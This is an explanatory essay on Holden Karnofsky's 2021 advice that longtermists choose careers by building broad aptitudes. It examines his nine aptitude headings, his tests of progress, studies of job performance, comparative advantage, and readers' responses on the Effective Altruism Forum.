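# Holden Karnofsky's aptitude-based career advice for longtermists

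## What the 2021 post recommends

Holden Karnofsky published *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 4, 2021. He encouraged people, especially those early in their careers, to find a broad kind of skill they could excel at and to build it in whatever job would teach it. He thought effective altruists usually started instead with a pressing problem or a specific role to aim for.

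Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some members back charities that save lives cheaply today. Others are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and many of them worry most about catastrophes that could end humanity. The journalist Ezra Klein, introducing The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, said their reasoning is that if people who might one day exist count morally, then even slightly improving the odds that countless generations get to live is worth a great deal. The movement calls a problem area that someone might work on, such as AI risk or pandemic prevention, a "cause."

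Karnofsky had worked on both sides of this divide. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends the ones it is most confident in, and then Open Philanthropy, which makes grants. GiveWell (2017) writes that Open Philanthropy began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

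When the post appeared, Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's chief executive. Eleven days later, in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, he announced that Alexander Berger would share the job. Karnofsky kept the longtermist half, which covered grants on AI risk and biosecurity and efforts to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future, so advising longtermists on their careers was closely related to his work. He left in April 2024 and now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's university biography, *Holden Karnofsky*.

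The post uses 80,000 Hours, an organization that offers free career advice and job listings to people who want to do good, as its reference point. Open Philanthropy was the organization's largest funder in 2021. Karnofsky wrote that he had spent much less time on career choice than 80,000 Hours had, but that he saw value in having more than one perspective. The jobs he had in mind overlapped heavily with those 80,000 Hours recommended, but he sorted them differently.

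### Causes, paths and aptitudes

A project manager at a technology company who has become worried about AI could plan her career by problem ranking. She would first judge which causes matter most, conclude that AI risk is at or near the top, and look for a role working on it. She might go further and choose a path, which is a planned route to a particular kind of role, often on a particular problem. For example, she might plan to run operations at an AI safety nonprofit.

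Karnofsky uses "aptitude" to mean a broad cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and later use on many problems. One aptitude includes setting goals, keeping a team on schedule and managing people well. Someone at a technology company can build it now, without waiting for an opening in AI. If she later joins an AI lab (an organization that develops advanced AI systems), she can use those skills there. She would then be transferring from the job where she built the aptitude to direct work, meaning a job whose own tasks address a priority cause.

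Karnofsky's practical objection to choosing a career by cause or path is that a young person gets poor feedback. Whether a job is open in a given cause, or on a given path, is largely luck. Someone who applies for the year's three suitable vacancies and gets none has learned little about her personal fit, which is how well she can expect to do in that kind of work compared with others who might do it. She also doesn't know what to try next. An aptitude is easier to test because many employers will let her practice it.

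Karnofsky drew the contrast more sharply in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he described two hypothetical project managers. The first hopes to learn skills that will get her a project management job at an effective altruist organization. The second has no such plan and is trying to find out whether she is good at project management, and to get better at it. Twenty years later, effective altruist organizations have all the project managers they need, but a good one is needed for an unusual job that nobody foresaw. Karnofsky thinks the second woman was working on the right question.

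He conceded in the same conversation that the distinction is fuzzy. An aptitude is also one kind of career capital, an idea that 80,000 Hours had promoted for years. Career capital consists of the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that put a person in a better position to do good later. The post mainly adds a claim about which kind of career capital to think about first.

### The nine headings

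The broadest category is building, running and boosting organizations. It covers project and people management, recruiting, fundraising, finance, events, office administration, corporate law and executive leadership. People can develop these skills at almost any organization that needs them, but Karnofsky is especially positive about small, growing ones, where a newcomer who takes whatever role is available often gets to try several others. Moving between specialties is usually possible, though less so for communications, accounting and law.

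People with political and bureaucratic aptitudes rise within a government, or a body such as the World Bank, and use their position to give longtermist goals more weight there, whereas organization builders, in the long run, help a group whose mission they already share. Karnofsky suggests first choosing an institution where the person could stay reasonably happy and productive for a long time while playing by the rules. Nearly any job there is then a reasonable start. He is cautious about graduate school as a first step, since a student can spend years there without learning much about the career, and he suggests that a junior role may be worth trying first.

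Karnofsky discusses research at some length because, he says, he knows it fairly well. Its questions include which causes are most promising, when AI might transform the world, how large various existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) are, and how a funder should divide money among grantees. He rates research among the hardest aptitudes to succeed at because it demands so much self-direction. A beginner can start without an employer by picking a claim or question, studying it in great depth, writing up a view with the reasoning laid out, and debating it with readers. The view doesn't have to be original. Karnofsky has found that writing out even a conventional position in detail tends to reveal its weak points. In a footnote, he warns that such questions expand into many smaller ones, and he says a beginner can switch to one of those. For example, the chance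 of a nuclear winter this century depends on the chance of a nuclear war, how much soot each weapon would produce, and what bigger weapons might exist, among other things.

Communicators bring well-grounded conclusions to people who have not yet accepted them. They start with an audience they understand better than most longtermists do. They can work in journalism or public relations, on longtermist topics or not, and blogging and podcasting also count.

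Karnofsky uses "entrepreneurship" to mean founding an organization that could keep functioning well after the founder leaves. He thinks the best founder is someone so convinced the organization should exist that she can hardly imagine doing anything else. He suggests that people without such a strong vision should probably take a job and learn about the world instead. For those who have one, a conventional startup is good practice, though it may take more than ten years before the founder can responsibly step away. Community building, by contrast, can start right away in the organizer's free time, with meetups and introductions among people they already know.

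The last three headings cover software engineering, information security and academia. Software engineers can work at AI labs, sometimes directly on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. They can also support organizations that do heavy data analysis, or earn enough to become serious donors. Information security specialists protect sensitive material, including material on AI and biological threats, from theft and tampering. Karnofsky knew of few effective altruists with advanced careers in that field, and he broadly agreed with a forecast by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser that dozens of security jobs focused on global catastrophic risks would probably exist within ten years. Academics can research longtermist questions, make longtermist ideas respectable within their disciplines, advise policymakers and teach. He advises them to succeed by their field's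 traditional standards before they worry much about relevance to longtermism.

Karnofsky admits that for information security and academia, an aptitude is hardly different from a career path. Aptitudes appeal because a person can build one almost anywhere and decide later what to use it for. Academia offers little of that freedom, since it usually means choosing a field early, earning a doctorate, building a publication record and working for years toward tenure. In the interview, Karnofsky said that someone who wants to be an economics professor should get an economics PhD, and that his framework has nothing to add.

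Karnofsky expected that his list was missing some aptitudes. He was open to hybrids, such as an engineer who manages other engineers. But because specialization is powerful, he recommended starting with one aptitude and adding a second when an opportunity turns up.

### Tests of progress

Under each heading, Karnofsky discusses how to tell whether one is "on track", and the tests vary a good deal. For organization builders, the evidence is ordinary success at work, such as raises, promotions and strong performance reviews. Karnofsky thinks one of the best signs is that a person's closest colleagues are enthusiastic and would give a glowing reference, provided those colleagues and their employer are impressive. He applies the same test to software engineers and information security specialists. Early on, he would put performing well ahead of believing in the employer's mission, as long as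 the work is reasonably enjoyable and sustainable. The mission should matter more later, once the person knows her strengths and is no longer improving fast.

Karnofsky judges whether a government career is going well by how quickly and impressively the person advances under the institution's own standards. Outsiders may not be able to judge this, so the person needs honest assessments from experienced insiders, and having such relationships is another sign that the career is going well. Karnofsky also considers how long the person can keep it up, because advancement in a bureaucracy depends heavily on staying put and meeting written and unwritten expectations year after year. He applies the same test to academics.

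Karnofsky sets out milestones for a researcher working alone, who can't measure her progress by promotions. She should be finding the time and actually producing written work, which he expects to be the hardest part for many people. She should have made several points that she judges to be new, valid and of some importance, and several people whose judgment she respects, and who have thought seriously about the subject, should agree with her. She should also be making connections that seem likely to lead to funding or a job, perhaps with dissidents who like her work when the leading organizations don't.

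Karnofsky guesses that someone who is an excellent fit for research would mostly reach these milestones in about a year of full-time independent effort, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time estimate adds up to only 0.4 to 0.6 of a full-time year because he assumes that part-time hours go further, as ideas keep developing between sessions. He counts from when the person sets time aside and means to do the work, even if she writes nothing for months, because difficulty getting started is part of what she is trying to find out about. Someone who falls short after a full-time year has some reason to doubt that she is an excellent fit. He calls these estimates a "very rough impression/guess" and gives none for people who are merely good fits.

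Karnofsky thinks communicators can get a fairly good sense of their aptitude in two to three years. A community organizer is doing well if, within one to three years, she has regular attendance in double digits and a handful of people likely to devote much of their careers to longtermist work. In its first couple of years, an organization should be financially sound, free of clear disasters and able to attract talent. After that, he considers how well it is doing a big judgment call.

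A project manager or a civil servant can pass the relevant test without ever working on a longtermist problem, so nearly anyone with a job can use the tests. Passing is evidence that someone has the aptitude, but it doesn't show whether they will later use it on longtermist problems. Karnofsky offers only his judgment on that step. For officials who are advancing well, he calls the odds of eventually working in some relevant part of the institution "reasonably good".

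### If direct work never comes

Karnofsky acknowledges that an aptitude may not lead to direct work, because longtermism was young in 2021 and had few jobs. He therefore includes an "aptitude-agnostic" vision, a set of things people can do for longtermism whatever their job.

The post recommends several social ways to support longtermism. People who are good at their jobs tend to know others who are good at theirs, and can interest them in longtermist ideas without pestering them. They can host meetups and conferences, or attend them and make them better for newcomers. They can be people whom outsiders respect and enjoy knowing. They can also act as vocal "customers" of the movement, saying what puts people like them off. Karnofsky lists raising children too, with visible awkwardness. He stresses that he is not telling anyone to have children, but thinks that raising them takes a great deal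 of work and probably makes the long-run future better.

Karnofsky deliberately put donating late in the list because he thought the movement had overemphasized it. Longtermists had no obvious equivalent of GiveWell's top charities, which could absorb gifts of any size. Donors without a favorite recipient could save and invest their money, or enter a donor lottery, in which contributors pool their money and one winner decides where the whole sum goes. Either option would spare them from struggling every year over where to give.

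The most demanding item is staying ready to switch jobs. The future is hard to predict, and someone who sees no route into direct work now may get a large opportunity later. But switching late in a career is hard and could mean much less pay, status and comfort, and Karnofsky thinks few people could do it. Those who could would probably have reserves of money and of physical and mental health. In the interview he added ties to the longtermist community, so that they would already be familiar with it when they switched. He believes that a person who excels at something rare and is truly prepared to move will often have a higher expected impact than someone who already holds a seemingly top-priority job but isn't performing excellently, sustainably or flexibly. He doesn't estimate how often such late opportunities arise or how many people take them.

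### Choosing an aptitude

Karnofsky declined to rank the aptitudes by how much good they do, because he thought differences within an aptitude were probably much larger than differences between aptitudes. He offered two rules of thumb instead.

The first rule is to "minimize N", where N is the number of people employers would prefer to you for the same skills. If a graduate could become roughly the 2,000th most sought-after software engineer in her part of the job market or the 50th most sought-after recruiter, the rule favors recruiting. Taken literally, the rule ignores the number of jobs, so it would favor ranking 50th in a field with ten openings over ranking 2,000th in a field with 10,000. Karnofsky's informal version, "Do what you'll succeed at," avoids this problem and is probably closer to what he meant.

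His second rule is to take intuitions and feelings seriously. Many people know by instinct what they want to try next, and he thinks they should usually follow that instinct even when an estimate of impact favors something else. He thinks good careers involve many experiments and wrong turns, and that people learn faster from experiments that excite them. He doesn't claim that the instinct is usually correct about where a person will end up.

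Both rules rest on Karnofsky's view of how long it takes to get very good at anything. He had given this view anonymously in a collection of interview excerpts, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2019), and a footnote to his 2021 post identifies the remarks as his. He said that reaching a world-class level might take 30 to 80 good hours a week, for 45 to 50 weeks a year, over at least five years and often ten to twenty, which comes to a minimum of 6,750 hours. Enjoying the work is close to a practical requirement if excellence takes a decade. He suspected that college misleads people about how long excellence takes, because a student can earn a top grade or run a club through a few months of unsustainable effort.

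The choice of cause still matters under this advice. Karnofsky said in the interview that someone with two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI job if she shares his view of how much AI matters this century. He also thought that some talents are not worth pursuing, and warned against careers that nearly everyone wants, such as some kinds of entertainment, where beginners are easy to replace and luck matters a great deal.

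Karnofsky also asked readers not to rely too heavily on the post. Any single framework for career choice can be too dogmatic for a particular case, so he wanted people to try several, including those that start from causes or paths. Giving career advice makes him nervous even with people he knows well, and more so on the internet, where strangers whose situations he knows nothing about might act on it. He closed by discouraging readers from making a radically different decision because of what they imagined a particular person would want them to do.

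## The case for putting fit first, and what studies of performance show

Karnofsky gives three reasons for starting with an aptitude. He thinks that how good someone is at her work usually matters more than which of his listed aptitudes she chooses. He also thinks she can soon tell from a job whether she suits an aptitude, but learns little from it about whether she chose the right cause. And because people predict their careers badly, he puts more value on skills that stay useful when plans change. The post makes these points briefly, and he defended them at more length in August 2021 in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, then the organization's head of research.

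### How the arguments depend on each other

Karnofsky told Wiblin that the job market is "really unfair". With each step up in ability, from okay to good to great to incredible, employers want a person much more. He thought the "predictable variance" between causes and paths is usually smaller than the variance in how good someone will be at the work, or at least close to it. Nobody knows which jobs will matter most in twenty years, but people who are better at whatever they are doing by then will do more good, and they will also know other people who are good at things. He pointed out that AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many of those people spent most of their careers outside AI.

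Karnofsky's comparison is a little uneven, because he counts the differences between causes only as far as a person can predict them, but counts the whole difference in performance. A 22-year-old doesn't know how good a recruiter she will be either. Differences in performance can guide her choice only if she can find out about them early, so his argument about variance depends on his argument about feedback.

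Karnofsky gave Wiblin the example of someone who wanted to work in AI and got a job at an AI organization. If she is doing well, she has evidence that she suits the aptitude, but not that she picked the right cause. Colleagues can tell her how she is doing even if they don't share her views about the future. She can study questions about causes in her spare time. Karnofsky also thinks evidence about aptitude stays reliable over time. A project manager who keeps getting raises will probably keep getting better at project management, while a good first year in a 20-year plan is weak evidence of how year 15 will go.

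When Wiblin asked why he believed aptitudes are easier to judge, Karnofsky answered, "I'm not really sure why I think that, to be honest." The claim is still plausible, since bosses and colleagues comment on people's work all the time and seldom on their choice of cause. But being easier to test doesn't make fit more important than cause, because someone could get excellent feedback for ten years at a company that makes no difference to anything she cares about.

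Karnofsky illustrates the argument from unpredictability with two project managers, one with a plan and one without. In his story, a job eventually turns up at an AI lab outside the movement. It isn't project management, but it takes many of the same skills, and a valued employee there gets a voice in some of the key issues. Either woman could take the job if she had become a good manager. The planner loses out only if her plan kept her from noticing that she was a mediocre manager, or from looking at jobs that weren't in it. The story is therefore a good reason to watch one's own progress and be willing to change plans, but not much of a reason to avoid having a cause in mind.

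Karnofsky thinks people give up little impact by spending their early years learning these things. Someone's impact per year at the start of a career, he said, is usually tiny compared with their impact once they are really good at something. His own first employer made predictions about macroeconomic events, for example, and he wanted to learn how to do that without knowing what he would use it for. It later helped him start an organization that answers difficult, poorly defined questions. If he had gone into AI at 23, he said, he wouldn't have been working on deep learning, the approach behind today's systems.

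Karnofsky acknowledged that it is hard to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice. He said he mostly looks at people he thinks are doing great things and asks how they got there. This method misses people who spent fifteen years building a skill and never found an important use for it.

Wiblin also knew many people who, like him, had taken jobs early on because the jobs seemed especially impactful, and had done very well. But he couldn't think of one who hadn't also expected to flourish in the role. Karnofsky said the same of founding GiveWell, which he was "on fire" to do. If nearly everyone who succeeded in both men's circles had a good fit and an important problem, their successes can't show which to look for first.

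### One person's options

The claim about variance is mainly about how much performance differs between people. Someone choosing a career needs to know how much her own performance would change from one option to the next, which could be much less.

Suppose Ana would perform at 8 as a recruiter and at 7 as a researcher, while Ben would perform at 2 and 1.75 in the same roles. Ana is four times as good as Ben at either job, but each of them gains only about 14% by choosing the job that suits them better. If research were worth 50% more per unit of performance, both should become researchers, even though the gap between Ana and Ben is far bigger than the gap between the two jobs.

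Most people probably fall somewhere between Ana and someone who is brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd review research from several fields in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), and note that some measurable traits, such as general mental ability, are associated with better performance in many kinds of work. To the extent that such traits explain success, people who do well in one job will do well in most others, and choosing among jobs will matter less than the gaps in performance between people suggest. Temperament also matters, since a sociable person might be a good recruiter but miserable doing research alone.

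Karnofsky limited his claim when Wiblin pressed him. He said that if he picked two of his listed aptitudes at random, he would probably bet on someone good at one over someone okay at the other. But he had listed those aptitudes because they all seemed important, and he thought plenty of others were much less likely to lead anywhere good. That selection removed much of the variation in importance before he compared it with the variation in performance, so his conclusion may not hold for someone weighing a listed aptitude against some other line of work.

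### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much better the fit has to be. Suppose a person's contribution is the value of the work multiplied by how well she does it. She has an offer in AI, where the work has a value of 3, but it suits her badly and she would perform at 0.5, so her contribution would be 1.5.

Her alternative is to build an aptitude outside AI. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that it later transfers to work with a value of 3, and that otherwise she stays in work with a value of 0.5. The expected value per unit of performance is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. To beat the AI job, she must perform above 1, which is more than twice as well as she would perform there. If the chance of transfer is only 0.1, the expected value falls to 0.75 and she must perform more than four times as well.

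| Chance of transfer | Expected value per unit of performance | How many times better she must perform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | more than 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | more than 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | more than 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | more than 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.25 | more than 1.3 |

This leaves out several things. Transfers take time. If hers came ten years into a forty-year career, with the same 0.4 chance, she would need to be 2.4 times as good instead of twice. But a job that fits badly may not last. Karnofsky described people who take the job they have calculated to be best, force themselves through it, burn out, and end up doing something they can stand. If that happened to her, the AI job would be worth less than 1.5.

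The chance of transfer probably also depends on how good she is. If employers prefer excellent people as strongly as Karnofsky thinks, excelling might raise her chance from 0.1 to 0.4, and the bar would drop from four times to two. Performance would then count twice, so I think his side of the argument should include this effect.

### What studies of performance measured

The best-known studies compare different people doing the same kind of work. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether performance follows a bell curve, with most people near the average, or a power law, in which a few people produce a very large share of the output. They gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they counted articles in the top five journals of each of 54 fields over nine and a half years, and the power law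 fit better in every field. In agriculture, a bell curve implies that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Results for politicians were more mixed, with the power law fitting better in 31 of 42 samples.

Beck and colleagues replied in 2014, in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, that the choice of measures may have produced the extreme skew. They argued that a measure of job performance has to reflect behavior and combine several behaviors, among other requirements. An article count is a result, and it depends on editors, co-authors and funding as well as on what the researcher does. O'Boyle and Aguinis may also have added to the skew by counting only researchers with at least one article in a top journal, which left out everyone who tried and failed to publish in one. They also looked at baseball players' career errors, which have a long tail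 too, perhaps partly because players with longer careers have more time to make errors.

O'Boyle and Aguinis sensibly left out people whom only a supervisor had rated, because employers often tell supervisors to grade on a curve. But as a result, their samples contain no ordinary project managers, recruiters or software engineers. Their results are relevant to Karnofsky's research and academic aptitudes but provide little evidence about organization building, his broadest category.

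Daniel and Todd cover more kinds of work, although they warn readers to check any particular figure before relying on it heavily. They report that the top 1% of workers produce 3% to 3.7% of output in less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier. Where output is more skewed, as in scientific citations, startup valuations and media sales, the top 1% account for between 4% and over 80%. Daniel and Todd give little weight to the psychologists' dispute over bell curves, partly because they doubt the statistical methods.

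All of those figures describe what people achieved, luck included, but a person choosing a career needs to know which differences could have been predicted. Daniel and Todd found good evidence of large predictable differences in science. Past citations predict later citations and awards, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Their best guess was that such differences are widespread in complex work whose results can vary enormously in scale, but they called this debatable, and the review made them slightly less confident of it. In a summary for a wider audience, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd wrote that differences in performance can be really important but are also "often oversold".

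Readers of the review also objected that an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median bestselling author is probably not 25 times more talented. She may be only slightly better, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. One reader pointed out that hardly anyone buys the tenth-best economics textbook, but a local landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper. Some of Karnofsky's aptitudes, such as writing for a mass audience, look more like the textbook market. Office management is probably closer to landscaping, so the reward for being exceptional at it would be smaller.

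Research on vocational interests comes closer to personal fit and bears on Karnofsky's advice to take one's own excitement seriously. *Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2011) combined results from 74 studies, which included 141 independent samples. Scores on a single interest scale correlated at .14 with job performance and .26 with performance in training. If interest and performance both follow bell curves, someone in the top half for interest has about a 54% chance of being in the top half for job performance and about a 58% chance for training, compared with 50% by chance alone. These numbers may be somewhat low, because people who dislike a kind of work tend not to take the job and so don't enter the samples.

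A single scale doesn't measure how well someone's interests match a particular job. Nye, Su, Rounds and Drasgow tried to measure the match in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interest congruence and performance* (2017), they and Van Iddekinge's team both found that interests predict performance, but their results for the match differed. A later research summary, QIC-WD's *Career Interests*, describes the match as moderately related to both task performance and persistence. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that people with stronger interests were less inclined to quit (a correlation of −.19). Persistence could matter a lot to Karnofsky's argument, since he thinks excellence takes many years.

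Still, correlations of this size fall far short of showing that the right job makes a person twice as productive. The interest studies, like those of skewed output, compare different people. To measure how much job choice changes one person's performance, researchers would need to follow the same people through different jobs, ideally ones they hadn't picked themselves.

### Expertise and ordinary talent

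Wiblin doubted that skills transfer between fields as easily as Karnofsky's advice assumes. Getting into a field depends partly on experience with its subject, such as AI, biosecurity or international relations, on knowing the people in it, and on knowing what everyone there already knows. He suggested that these are, to some extent, aptitudes of their own.

Karnofsky agreed that some jobs require knowledge of a particular subject. An AI policy advisor will eventually need to know about AI, though early on she can test whether she is good at advising by working on an unrelated subject. Many government roles ask only for experience in a general area such as science and technology, and a manager may not need subject expertise at all. He also thought people could learn some fields very fast. Several of the best AI scientists he knew had been biologists or physicists and had caught up "frighteningly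 quickly".

In that reply, the chance of transfer depends on the job, which seems right. But the biologists and physicists he had in mind are people who made it into AI, and he didn't say how many others had tried. A reader using his advice would have to estimate her own chance of transfer, and in the worked example the answer depends heavily on whether that chance is nearer 0.1 or 0.4.

Wiblin also worried about people who will never be exceptional at anything. Someone like that might be able to do good work on an important problem, but could take Karnofsky's advice to mean that she should concentrate on whatever she is best at. She would then miss the chance to work on that problem and still not get the special rewards that go to the very best.

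Karnofsky said he worried about this "a little bit". He thought his argument scaled down well enough, though he hadn't built a model. He reasoned that being good is better than being okay, and that people who are good at their jobs get to know others who are good at theirs. He then restricted the claim to his listed aptitudes, which excludes the worst cases.

It doesn't deal with all of them. With the same invented numbers, someone who would perform only 30% better outside AI needs more than a 72% chance of transfer for leaving to make sense. A person with several roughly equal talents gains little from putting fit first, and more from asking what each talent could be used for. How common such people are depends on how steeply rewards rise below the top. Daniel and Todd cite a 1990 meta-analysis in which performance in highly complex jobs, such as attorney or physician, varied about 1.5 times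 as much, relative to the average, as in jobs of medium complexity. So going from okay to good may be worth more in professional work than elsewhere, although this evidence again compares different people.

### Comparative advantage and "minimize N"

Ben West, who has talked to many job applicants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, says that some of them misunderstand comparative advantage. An applicant who is the best in the world at optimizing her company's obscure database might conclude that her comparative advantage is to stay there, because effective altruist organizations don't need that skill. West objects that comparative advantage also depends on what the world needs, not only on what people are good at. A graphic designer at the 40th percentile, working at the right organization, is sometimes worth more than the world's best optimizer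 of that database.

Economists say a person has a comparative advantage in a task when they give up less than others to do it. In an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, the basketball star LeBron James could mow his lawn in two hours, or earn $30,000 in that time by filming a commercial. His neighbor Kaitlyn would need four hours, in which she could otherwise earn $50. Kaitlyn should mow the lawn, even though James is faster, because she gives up much less to do it. That would still be true if James were the best mower in the world and many celebrities earned more than he did from commercials.

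Taken literally, Karnofsky's rule to "minimize N" would have James mow lawns, because nobody ranks above him at mowing. Nobody ranks above the database expert in her specialty either. Karnofsky's broad headings partly protect against this, because they class her as a software engineer, and thousands of software engineers may rank above her. But the more narrowly someone defines her aptitude, the better her N looks, and the rule sets no limit on how narrow the definition can be. The rule works best for choosing among aptitudes of similar value, which is roughly how Karnofsky regarded those on his list.

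The value of a skill also depends on what other people are doing. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of a group in which many people run events but nobody does the marketing. No one comes, so the events achieve nothing, and even a mediocre marketer could make a large difference. A person who looked only at how her own skills rank would miss this need.

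Applicants usually can't work this out for themselves, because they don't know who else has applied. Two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs could compare their strengths and divide the jobs sensibly, but West thinks that situation is rare. The hiring manager knows who has applied, so West recommends applying and letting the organization judge.

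## What readers said and how the post was used

By mid-2026 Karnofsky's post had 37 comments and 464 points from readers' votes on the Forum. It scored far higher than anything else published there in June 2021. At an earlier count it had 448 points and the runner-up had 240. Points measure readers' approval but can't show whether the advice worked, because people can vote the day they read the post, years before they could test the advice in their careers.

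The comments are more informative because several readers compared the advice with their own careers or others they had watched. Staff at 80,000 Hours also replied and mostly agreed.

### Readers who agreed

Max Daniel, who wrote the review of performance research with Benjamin Todd, agreed "emphatically" with almost all of the post and expected to send it to many people. He strongly suspected that reading something like it in 2016 would have saved him from many career mistakes, though he wasn't sure his intuitions about careers were any good. He was blunter than Karnofsky about some of the advice. He thought people should quit a job that is going badly by ordinary standards and try something else, even if the employer has a reputation for high impact, and should give less weight to advice from members of the movement who know little about them.

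Another reader asked whether Daniel really wanted gut feelings to count for more than impact estimates in choosing a cause. Daniel said he basically meant choosing a type of work. But he also thought the question of which cause is most important might matter less for a career, especially early on, than some people believe.

A reader further along in a career thought Karnofsky was "spot-on". The reader wrote that much of what people learn at work, such as how to get things done, communicate, plan their time and manage their boss, has nothing to do with the topic they work on. The reader added that people may not notice they lack these skills. For example, someone whose request for help is turned down may conclude that the colleague was unwilling, when the request was badly made. Three years later, the same person might ask well and get the help. The reader expected that people's ability to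 contribute would grow enormously over their first five to ten years of work, and advised them to consider a more impactful role once they stop learning.

This testimony is useful because Karnofsky's argument depends on skills carrying over from one topic to another. But if these skills don't depend on the topic, a beginner could also learn them in a job on a priority cause. The argument is strongest for someone who can't get such a job, or who would learn less in it.

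In a separate discussion, two people who give career advice said they had come to favor Karnofsky's approach. One found it held up better than cause-based advice when people were unsure which cause to choose. The other noticed that it gave students and recent graduates more chances to experiment, because they could learn about their aptitudes from clubs, coursework and jobs outside the movement. Both had seen other people try to plan careers, but neither reported how those careers turned out.

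### Degrees and emergencies

A Forum user called Linch liked the post enough to share it with his interns, but raised two objections. The first was that conventional success didn't seem to have helped the longtermists he knew. He estimated that more than 60% of those with PhDs from top programs regretted finishing them, and that more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted theirs.

Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant to recommend collecting impressive credentials. He is skeptical of advanced degrees unless someone is confident they want a career that requires one. For organization builders, he meant ordinary success at work, which an outsider might not be able to see.

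Daniel, who had praised conventional success in his own comment, decided he had described his view badly. He cared more about whether people are constantly working near the limit of what they can do, and whether those around them can think of anyone better at it. A PhD may provide neither, because the advisor may be a poor mentor, or the student may spend years on tasks that are too easy or use only a few narrow skills. Daniel still took Linch's figures as a reason for somewhat more doubt.

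I think the figures are stronger evidence against long degrees than against focusing on aptitudes. Linch gave no sample size, and he suspected that longtermists outside the San Francisco Bay Area valued doctorates more. His acquaintances may also include an unusual number of people who trained for one career and then changed their minds about what mattered. A doctor who now works on AI risk has a reason to regret medical school, and a contented professor may never have joined his circle. Even so, the regrets are a reason to worry that success in one field may not transfer to another, since many of these people had presumably done well enough to finish demanding programs.

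Linch's second objection was about Karnofsky's view that excellence usually takes a decade or more. Some of the greatest successes Linch could think of came from short, intense and perhaps unsustainable efforts. Early cryptocurrency traders had changed their lives abruptly to seize an opportunity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he thought, amateur forecasters and the independent modeler Youyang Gu had mostly done better than established experts doing similar work. He also cited VaccinateCA, a volunteer effort to help Californians find vaccines. The mRNA vaccines and much of the work on testing and sequencing were important exceptions.

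He expected a longtermist emergency to look similar, with generally competent people dropping everything to do hard jobs outside their specialties. If so, doing some emergency work in calmer times would be good preparation. Someone advancing steadily in a competitive profession might be too absorbed in it to notice the opportunity.

Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed quickly in a new and neglected area, such as AI safety research at the time. He was less sure that the most important opportunities would be like that. He expected many of them to go to people who were already senior in AI labs or government, knew how to run large projects, or had spent years working with large AI models, advantages that a generalist couldn't acquire quickly. He also doubted that people need to practice dropping everything, as long as they aren't too attached to their current job or community. But he thought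 that entering a field where people can reach the top unusually quickly could be an excellent move, because a young person could take on a lot of responsibility early.

The two men disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Linch acknowledged that many of the successful cryptocurrency traders were already very good at finance or programming, and that a leader of VaccinateCA had excelled in an earlier software career. Daniel added that spotting a strange opportunity and acting on it is a skill that improves with practice. Some traders, for example, flew repeatedly to South Korea to get around limits on moving money. Neither Linch nor Karnofsky counted the people who dropped everything and achieved little, or those who spent ten years preparing for an emergency that called for people with other skills.

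### A reader who thought the post had hurt his plans

About six months after reading the post, another reader said it had probably been "net-negative" for his life plans. It had led him to think he could carry on more or less as before, with a little more attention to organization building, research or communication. He now thought this was a bad plan and that if many people adopted it, they would be very unlikely to solve AI alignment. He preferred to ask what needs to happen in the world, work out which skills that requires, and build those. He also told readers to be suspicious of career advice that leaves them doing roughly what they had already planned.

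He identifies a real weakness. Almost any job builds some aptitude, so a reader can easily describe her present job as preparation. Karnofsky asks readers to excel and to be truly ready to move, but she can put off testing this readiness for decades. Karnofsky also warns against making radical changes on someone's advice, so a reader who changed very little could reasonably think she had followed his advice.

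The same commenter argued that Karnofsky's approach makes sense for a community but could hold back an exceptional person. If only geniuses were listening, he would recommend long shots with very large payoffs, such as startups. He wouldn't recommend them to a broad audience, because more people would fail and the community would be left with many members who were less useful when it needed them.

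An example with invented numbers separates the two parts of this argument. Suppose a safe career is worth 1, and a long shot is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. For someone with a 3% chance of success, the long shot is worth 3 on average, so she should take it. For someone with a 0.3% chance, it is worth only 0.3, so she shouldn't. A community adding up everyone's results would also advise the first person to take the long shot and the second not to.

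A community can usually bear risk better than one person can. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of success, each will probably fail, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The community has a separate reason for caution only if its members' attempts tend to fail together, or if it badly needs a reserve of capable people. The commenter suggested that such a reserve would probably be useful in an emergency.

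Each person's odds matter most here, and few people know early on whether they are exceptional. Karnofsky's tests of progress could help them find out. His advice also allows for long shots such as founding an organization. The commenter wasn't sure he had the balance right, and suspected he was now investing too little in skills for the long run.

### What readers found missing

One reader, enthusiastic about effective altruism but ambivalent about longtermism, found the longtermist framing "somewhat unwelcoming" because most of the aptitudes seemed just as useful for other ways of doing good. The reader compared the post to career advice addressed to women even though gender mattered to only a few parts of it.

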